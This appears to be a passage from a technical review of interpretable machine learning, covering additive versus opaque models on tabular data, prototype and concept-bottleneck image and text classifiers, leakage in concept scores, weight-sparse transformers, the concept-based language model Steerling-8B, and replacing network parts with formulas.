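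According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially on small datasets, unless the outcome depends mainly on many features acting together. Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 cases. With more cases, an opaque model could learn more of the joint patterns, so its lead might grow.

An opaque model can also be the less accurate one. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, whole tables as text and asked it to predict the missing outcomes without any tools. Its average accuracy on 11 small datasets was about 64%. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best standard method.

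To find out why, Garnelo and Czarnecki randomly mixed the tables' columns into fewer or more new columns. Standard methods did as well or better with more columns, but the language model got worse. With about 16 columns or more, it was usually no better than guessing the most common class. A company that uses a language model this way may gain accuracy by switching to logistic regression.

The study also showed that testing language models on public data can give misleading results. The researchers removed every case of one class from the examples and asked for predictions on those cases. A method that learned only from the examples could never give the missing label. The language model gave it almost every time for two famous datasets, so it must have memorised them in training. If either candidate includes a language model, a developer should run the replacement test on private or recent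 records.

### When a readable model improves the data

Readable models can help people correct errors in the data, but a comparison on a fixed dataset misses this benefit. In Rudin's project on manhole fires, described earlier, such a comparison would have shown logistic regression and the opaque methods performing about equally well. It would not have included the corrections to the data that came from engineers reading the logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues argue more generally that combining messy data with complicated opaque models leads to worse decisions in practice.

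The manhole project is only one case, and Rudin doesn't report accuracy before and after the corrections. An opaque model would also benefit from cleaner data. In a fair comparison, experts would read the simple model first and fix the data errors they find, then both models would be retrained on the corrected records before the test. If the opaque model outperforms the simple one by more than the tolerance, the simple one will still have been useful for finding errors.

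### Whether the trade-off is a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The FICO data provide a counterexample, which is enough to show that they don't necessarily conflict. Rudin and colleagues went further in 2021, writing that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy on fixed datasets. In 2025, Rudin made the narrower claim that very sparse models perform about as well as opaque ones on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes.

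The narrower claim fits the evidence on credit and customers leaving a bank, where the gaps were at most about 1.5 points. It also fits the broader evidence on additive models for yes-or-no outcomes, when they are compared with boosted trees. A developer with such data should expect a simple model to come close, and should ask for evidence before choosing an opaque one.

The forest and gesture data support the view that interpretability trades off against accuracy, at least for logistic regression and ordinary trees. The results for numerical outcomes also support it, since even the additive model had clearly larger errors on average than CatBoost. Developers with many interacting measurements, several classes and plenty of data can expect to lose accuracy with a simple model.

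Tabular foundation models make the general claim harder to defend than it was in 2021. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no real progress on many noisy problems and could not make any. TabICLv2 had a higher average accuracy than the explainable boosting machine on all four collections, but this doesn't refute her, because the collections mix noisy datasets with nearly noise-free ones. Testing her claim would require sorting the datasets by noise and comparing the two models within each group.

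## Building image and text classifiers around examples and named concepts

The pixels in a photograph, unlike the columns in a loan table, don't mean anything on their own. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the strength of one colour at one spot. A rule such as "if the red value at row 100, column 80 is above 0.6, predict cardinal" is easy to follow but useless, because moving the bird ten pixels to the left changes the value. An additive model would need a curve for every pixel and would fail for the same reason. Single words mean more than single pixels, which helps explain why CLIPPER's word rules did well on spam. But "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a fraudulent email can create urgency without using any particular word.

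Designers of interpretable image and text classifiers let a neural network convert the raw input into a few quantities that people might recognise, usually similarities to stored examples or scores for named concepts. They make only the last step readable, where the model computes its prediction from these quantities.

### Comparing image patches with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which they trained to identify 200 species of birds. It stores ten prototypes per species. Each prototype is the network's numerical description of a small patch from a training photograph, such as a sparrow's head. ProtoPNet classifies a new photograph in four steps:

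1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and describes each cell by a list of 128 to 512 numbers.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the cell with the closest description.
3. It converts the distance between the two into a similarity score.
4. For each species, it multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

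The similarity score for prototype $p_j$ is:

$$s_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $z$ runs over the 49 cells, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives 1.5. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored head of that species and 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, those two matches add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's total.

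Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes to minimise a loss with three terms:

$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda_1\,\text{cluster}+\lambda_2\,\text{separation}$$

Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to many classes and penalises wrong predictions. The cluster term is the average squared distance between a training image's best-matching patch and the nearest prototype of its own species. The separation term is minus the same average for the nearest prototype of any other species. An image with squared distances of 0.1 to its own species' nearest prototype and 0.9 to the nearest prototype of another species contributes $0.1\lambda_1-0.9\lambda_2$. Minimising the cluster and separation terms moves patches towards prototypes of the right species and away from the rest.

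The second stage replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of its species, so that people can see it. The third stage adjusts the weights in the final sum and pushes the weights that link a prototype to other species towards zero. This mostly removes reasons of the form "it isn't a cardinal because it has a sparrow's head".

### Accuracy of prototype networks

In 2018, Chen, Li and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network on cropped bird photographs. ProtoPNet's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but left the reader with 30 prototypes per species to examine.

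The most recent broad comparison is from August 2026, by Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*. The table shows some of the methods they included. The first row is an ordinary image network:

| Method | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
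| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 95.0% |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

OPAL, the researchers' own method, beat the ordinary network on all five datasets. Across nine image networks, it matched or beat the ordinary version in 39 of 45 comparisons, and its largest loss was one point. But the training settings may have suited OPAL better than the ordinary networks. The ordinary ConvNeXt-Base, a larger version of the network in the first row, scored only 82.1% on cars, 5.7 points below the smaller one. The results are therefore stronger evidence that OPAL avoids large losses in accuracy than that it improves accuracy.

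OPAL also uses detectors as prototypes instead of stored training patches. Each class has five detectors, and those from all classes compete at every point in the image. The explanation shows where each of the predicted class's five detectors responded most strongly, next to patches from other images that triggered the same detector. The reader has to work out what those patches have in common.

### Matches that people do not see

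ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers inside the network, and those lists need not reflect what people notice. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks and identifies the quality and number of prototypes as the main problem. It reproduces an example from Kim and colleagues in which a related network, ProtoTree, gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of image patches that look different to people. Even when two patches look alike, the score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the match.

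Prototypes can also be redundant or irrelevant. *Diverse by Design* (2026) shows that five of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the American goldfinch matched the background and two matched the wing. Retraining the same network can produce different prototypes.

To detect these faults, Kim and colleagues asked people to judge the similarity of matched patches and compared their judgements with the network's. Researchers can also change only the colour of a patch and see whether the score falls. Another test is to change the background outside the highlighted box. If the score changes, the box doesn't show everything the match depends on, which can happen because the network computes each cell's description from an area larger than the box. For datasets with labelled body parts, researchers can also check whether a prototype always matches the same part.

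Each repair addresses part of the problem. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, so the reader can look for what they share. LucidPPN scores colour separately from shape and texture. ProtoPDebug lets people mark misleading prototypes and retrains the network to avoid them, though Elhadri and colleagues warn that following people's preferences can lower accuracy. ProtoPool and ProtoPShare share prototypes between classes to reduce duplicates. In the August 2026 comparison, ProtoPShare was only 74.7% accurate on birds and ProtoPool was 85.5% accurate.

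### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck network makes its prediction from named intermediate quantities. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It first predicts ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then predicts the grade from those findings alone.

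Suppose a simplified version estimates the probability of severe arthritis from three concepts, using made-up weights and a constant of −3.0:

| Concept | Network's score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Narrow joint space | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Calcification | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The total is −0.5, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 38%. A radiologist sees on the X-ray that the joint space is clearly narrow, so she changes that score from 0.2 to 1. This raises its contribution to 3.0, the total to 1.9 and the probability to 87%. If she then decides that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the total falls to 0.1 and the probability to 52%. As with an additive model's curves, these changes are not causal effects.

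Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits the concept detector to the images, and the final step to the true concept labels.
- Sequential training fits the detector first, then fits the final step to the detector's scores.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the loss on the final label plus $\lambda$ times the loss on the concepts.

With joint training, a $\lambda$ of zero gives an ordinary network with no reason to respect the concept names. The table shows the errors for knees, on a scale where grades run from 0 to 3, and the share of birds that each model misclassified using 112 concepts such as wing colour:

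| Model | Typical error, knee grade | Error rate, birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

In these 2020 results, using concepts did not reduce accuracy on knees, where radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Later designs, called concept embedding models, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score and often match the accuracy of ordinary networks. According to Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, the gain comes mainly from extra information in those lists.

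The same design works for text. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies emails as legitimate or fraudulent using six concepts, including time pressure and requests for a reply. The model was right on 92.3% of test emails. The paper doesn't report an ordinary network's accuracy on the same emails, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by using concepts.

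### Whether people correct the right concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing the network's scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two knee concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But real users make mistakes and may not bother to correct anything.

Bogani and colleagues let members of the public change the concepts for emails and for photographs of two sparrow species. People changed 22% of the wrong email concepts and 9% of the right ones. For birds, where the concepts were easier to see, they changed 33% and 5%. About a third of participants never changed a concept. People classified 88% of bird cases correctly when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't, but emails showed no such difference. People chose when to change concepts, so the difference for birds may partly reflect which cases and participants were involved.

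### Hidden information in concept scores

A concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a jointly trained knee network scores bone spurs at 0.95 when other signs in the X-ray point to severe arthritis, and at 0.75 when they don't. Both scores mean "present", so the concept looks accurate. But if the concept's weight is 10, the 0.2 difference adds 2.0 to the total. A radiologist would think the model was relying on bone spurs, and "correcting" the score to 1 would change the prediction for no medical reason.

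Leakage is especially likely when the concepts leave out information that the prediction depends on. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training rewards the network for encoding any clues about spread in the scores for other concepts.

A developer can detect leakage by replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy should rise or stay the same, so a fall suggests that the final step relied on something other than the concepts. On one artificial dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that were both about 99% accurate on concepts and on the final label. With the true concepts, one did as well as a final step trained on them directly and the other did 30 points worse, a difference that testing concept accuracy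 alone would have missed.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares a network's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. If 10% of photographs show pairs of equally common species with identical concepts, that limit is 95%, because a classifier using only the concepts has to guess between the two species and will get about half of those photographs wrong. A network that scores 97% must be using information beyond the concepts.

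Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage for each concept:

$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the final label, $I(c_i,y)$ is how much of it the true concept removes, and $I(\hat c_i,y)$ is how much the network's score removes. If the true bone-spur label removes 20% of the uncertainty and the score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A second measure applies the same comparison to information about other concepts. Across eight datasets, networks with higher CTL generally lost more accuracy under correction, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84.

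A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a model is readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured four designs, with one training run each, and one of them, ECBM, scored almost zero. It did so because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts didn't need to carry hidden information.

The most reliable fix for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no and train the final step separately on the true labels. Scores of 0.75 and 0.95 both round to yes, so the final step can't use the difference between them. This approach can reduce accuracy, as Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model suggests. Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and too high a value can make the final predictions worse. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that predicts the network's internal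 representation of each concept from the concept itself, which discourages extra information in that representation.

Other designs carry the extra information separately from the named concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes adding unnamed concepts next to the named ones, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses direct connections from the image to the final step. These designs can preserve accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, but the reader then sees only part of the reason for a prediction. Correcting a named concept may also have little effect, because the same information can still reach the final step through the unnamed concepts or direct connections.

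### Who supplies the concept labels

Labelling ten concepts on each of the 36,369 knee X-rays takes more than 360,000 judgements. Bogani and colleagues trained the final step of their sparrow model on only 51 photographs, but used 28,470 labels to train its concept detectors. The labelling can be worth the effort if the concepts are good. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

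Concept labels that take less work to produce can be wrong. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled all crows as having black wings. A bird photographed from behind may then have the label "striped breast" although its breast isn't visible. Bogani and colleagues avoided such photographs and checked the remaining labels by hand.

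Developers can avoid most of this labelling by asking a language model to list the visible traits of each species. CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, can then score how well each trait fits a photograph. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes this second step, in which CLIP converts each concept word and the image into lists of numbers that can be compared.

High accuracy is poor evidence that the scores for such concepts match their names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if an ordinary image description already separates the classes, enough random concept lists will very probably separate them too. The number needed grows in proportion to the length of the description. A long list of traits can therefore give accurate predictions even if CLIP scores "hooked beak" by something unrelated to beaks. A developer can test for this by replacing the traits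 with the same number of random lists and retraining the final step. If accuracy barely falls, the original accuracy is little evidence that the scores measure the named traits. Developers still need to check a sample of the scores against photographs. *Concept Flow Models* instead arranges small groups of concepts in a tree, which makes random concepts less likely to separate the classes.

### Medical images and signals

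Prototypes can reveal a flaw that test error would miss. Elhadri and colleagues show a version of PIP-Net, trained to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, that learned a coloured patch as one of its prototypes for "benign". The patch appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. Like the asthma pattern, this shortcut could be unsafe in a clinic. On X-rays of ankle fractures, PIP-Net learned prototypes that matched recognised types of fracture.

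These networks also have limitations with medical images. Most start from image networks designed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, but a mammogram has millions of pixels. Shrinking a ten-megapixel mammogram to that size merges about 200 pixels into one, so a calcium deposit ten pixels wide would be smaller than a single pixel. Elhadri and colleagues report that prototypes in medical applications often miss the relevant region.

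In recordings such as heart or brain traces, it is unclear what counts as a meaningful part of the signal. Only four of the 53 papers in the review dealt with sequences. MMPNet, a network for several kinds of data, stores patterns that nobody can convert back into a form people can inspect.

There is less evidence from clinicians than the medical examples suggest. Koh and colleagues did not have radiologists use their knee model. Bogani and colleagues describe a study by Furby and colleagues in which people with expertise in dermatology corrected concepts on skin images. The study had no group that worked without the model and no group that saw only its predictions, so it can't show whether the concepts or the corrections helped.

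### How much of the network people can read

The final step of a prototype or concept network can be as readable as a score card, but it can also be large. The bird model has 22,400 weights in its final step, one for each pairing of its 112 concepts and 200 species. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network as the final step of their knee model. Replacing it with a weighted sum made corrections less effective, for reasons they couldn't explain.

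In both designs, as in KernelICL, the part that produces the similarities or concept scores is still opaque. A reader can work out what happens if "bone spur" changes from yes to no, but not which changes to the X-ray would make the network report a bone spur. The concept's name isn't enough to tell them either. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post-hoc methods to concept networks and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

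Concepts can still make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The jointly trained concept network still misclassified 48.2% of the birds, but the ordinary network misclassified 62.7%. The concept network probably did better because species with different backgrounds shared the same concepts.

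The two designs differ most in what a reader can check. A radiologist can decide whether an X-ray shows a bone spur without knowing how the network reached its answer. She can't check a similarity of 3.9 in the same way, because she doesn't know which aspects of the two patches it measures. When someone must be able to verify a decision, a short list of yes-or-no concepts is therefore the better choice, provided the reader can recognise them and the final step uses nothing else. If the radiologist confirms every concept herself, the opaque network no longer affects the result, which then comes from an ordinary model for tabular data.

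## Making language models readable or replacing their parts with code

The image and text classifiers in the previous section have a readable last step, but most of each network stays opaque. Researchers have tried three ways to make more of a language model readable. They train it with so few connections that people can trace them, make it compute its output from named concepts, or work out what one part does and write that as a short formula or program.

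A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which hold a long list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and neurons combine the numbers at a single token. Finally, the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities.

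### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so every neuron is connected to thousands of numbers and usually responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code without most of these connections. Their procedure at OpenAI was:

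1. Start with an ordinary network and take a normal training step.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping a smaller share each time until about halfway through training, then hold that share fixed.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other part of the network held at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

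Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues disabled only the circuit for a task and left the rest of the network running, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

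### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

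| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested, short | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Nested, long | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

These numbers are made up, but the complete model does make this mistake on long lists, as Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability make it too. The researchers also tricked the model into closing a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment above it. They predicted these failures before observing them, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

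The researchers examined only three of the 20 tasks in this detail, chose them because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. Finding a circuit without knowing the task in advance would be harder. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts left out of that circuit's simplified description have another 1,217.

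### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of similar ability. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues cite figures showing that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying blocks and about 60 trillion for everything else. They expect sparse models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

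Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) this way.

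The circuits also may not describe everything the network does. Holding a part at its average value is a fairly lenient test of whether it is irrelevant. In a stricter test called causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces the part's values with those it had on unrelated texts, and also swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully pass. Drori, who trained a similar sparse model, raised this concern in a 2026 essay, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

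### Bridges to an ordinary model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain an ordinary model that people already use. To try this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal numbers before every attention and neuron step. The sparse model is trained to predict text and also to take over from the ordinary model partway through. If the ordinary model runs the first layers and the sparse model runs the rest, the output should hardly change. Bridges try to match the models' intermediate steps, while distillation usually matches only their outputs.

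The researchers tested the bridges on an ordinary four-layer model. They gave it text with an opening double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal to "single", and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

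Both results are preliminary and concern one signal chosen by hand in a very small model. Gao and colleagues suggest applying bridges to frontier models only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, because matching everything such a model does would take too many resources.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may also be used in others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could say when a weight matters in any text. Their test has four steps:

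1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change.
2. Show a language model the places where they change most, and have it write up to 100 short Python functions that try to pick out such places.
3. Run the network with the weight switched on only where a function says it matters, then only where the function says it doesn't.
4. Choose the best function and test it on new text.

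Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight is switched on only at the positions where the function predicts it matters, the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so the function recovers 90% of the effect. If the weight is switched on only at the other positions, the loss is 0.0008 above normal, so those positions account for 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 80% (100% − 20%), which is 80%. A function passes if it scores at least 75% and selects no more than half of all positions.

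The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

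Some of the successful functions are very simple. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, a function that checks whether the current word is "import" or "from" recovers essentially all of the weight's effect. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights, and the functions for these weights separate numbers by features such as how many digits they have.

The comparison between sparse and ordinary models is more reliable than the percentages. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used four language models to write functions, and the sparse models scored higher with all four, but the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which model wrote the functions. The functions also show when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases. Most depend on only one or two neighbouring tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "inside an unfinished quotation".

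Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that weights fixed at zero are trivial to explain, so the great majority of all weights in a sparse model have explanations. That is true but not very informative. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have reliable explanations, 99.15% of all weights count as explained, even though most of the non-zero weights are not.

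### Named concepts in Steerling-8B

A second approach makes a language model express its internal state in named concepts just before it chooses a token. The largest such model discussed here is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has about eight billion parameters and is a diffusion model, meaning it learns to fill in hidden tokens, several at a time, instead of always predicting the next one. All the results below are the company's own.

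The design extends the concept bottleneck networks described earlier. Before the final step, Steerling-8B splits its list of internal numbers into three parts and adds them together again. The score for a possible token $y$ is:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ measures how active named concept $i$ is, from 0 to 1, and $K_i$ is that concept's list of numbers. $W_y$ is the list for token $y$, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. The second sum does the same for unnamed concepts, which the model develops by itself. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder that neither kind of concept covers.

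The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Guide Labs got the names by using language models to tag millions of documents and merging the tags, then trained another model to label passages throughout the training data. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address".

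The company also showed annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, raters scored how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that people had written.

### Whether the named concepts drive the output

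A model can learn to report sensible concepts without using them to produce its answers. Steerling-8B's design rules out the simplest version of this problem, because the concepts are terms in the sum that gives each token its score. Removing a term from the sum changes the score by exactly the amount reported. But this doesn't show how much of the score comes from named concepts, or whether the names are right.

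Guide Labs reports that named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the scores on average. Suppose a token's score is 4.0, with 1.0 from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. By the company's measure, concepts account for 87.5% of this score, but named concepts account for only 25%. Up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to a single token, so a reader may also have many to examine.

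The names can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, which is the leakage described earlier. To discourage leakage, the company at first used the true concept labels in place of the model's own predictions during training. It gradually phased this out by the end of a second training stage, because the labels aren't available when people use the model.

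A more direct test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes to match. Guide Labs did this for 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Strengthening it, after first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
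| Strengthening it, after second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the first stage, strengthening a concept made it appear more in the model's writing than asking for it did, but the writing got worse. Strengthening also worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly Guide Labs pushed them. In the second stage, the company added training that rewards the model for activating a strengthened concept and for producing words associated with it. The later improvement therefore shows that a developer can teach a model to respond to its concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts controlled the model's writing from the start.

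The module that handles the concepts contains only about 4% of the parameters. The rest of the network determines which concepts are active, and Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can follow how it does so.

### What the concepts cost

Guide Labs compared small models of several sizes with and without the concept module, and concluded that the module adds a small performance penalty that stays fixed as models scale. In these tests, ten times as much computing lowered the loss by about 13% for ordinary next-token models and about 15% for the same models with the module. For diffusion models, the figures were about 12% and 15%.

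These figures show no sign that the concept models fall further behind as size increases, but they overstate how well those models scale. The list of concepts is equally long at every size, so it takes up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters and holds back the smallest models most. Guide Labs acknowledges that the concept models improve faster partly because the list takes up a smaller share of larger models. The largest of these small models also used only about 1/250 as much computing as Steerling-8B, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much performance is lost at that size.

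Guide Labs used the small models to predict that Steerling-8B would have a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The 0.11 difference is the forecast error and doesn't measure how much using concepts hurts performance.

One of Guide Labs' smaller experiments gives more direct evidence that interpretability can reduce a model's ability. The company tried leaving out the remainder term, so that concepts accounted for 100% of every score by definition. The model lost enough ability that the company kept the term.

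The company also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The table shows the average of seven tests, followed by two of them, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
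| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

According to Guide Labs, the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so some of Steerling-8B's shortfall may come from less training. The models also differ in data and design, so the table doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from less training and how much from the concepts. The other models' scores come from their own developers' reports, possibly under different test conditions.

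All of these models are far from the frontier. Steerling-8B solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in a test called HumanEval.

### Replacing parts with formulas and programs

The third approach is to write down what part of a network computes, replace the part with that description, and measure how much worse the network performs. For instance, the first head in the bracket circuit computes something close to "open brackets divided by tokens so far", which can be written in one line of code.

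Gao and colleagues made a few such replacements while simplifying their circuits. The last two columns show how much the loss per token rose across ordinary Python code:

| Part | Replacement | With the replacement | With the part set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input to an attention head, quotation circuit | A constant | 0.000026 | 0.000147 |
| One layer's contribution to the nesting signal | A linear formula based on an earlier layer | 0.0007 | 0.004 |
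| Final neuron layer's outputs in the bracket circuit | A linear formula | 0.000058 | 0.000269 |

In each case, the simple formula avoids about four fifths of the damage that removing the part would do. But these are small pieces of small networks, and errors can build up. If 10,000 replacements each raised the loss by 0.000026 and the effects added together, the total increase would be 0.26. It could be larger, because each replacement slightly changes the inputs to later ones.

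Researchers have also turned complete networks into programs, though these networks were much simpler than language models. In the 1990s, they extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory from one step to the next. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1", are enough to represent a network that adds two binary numbers.

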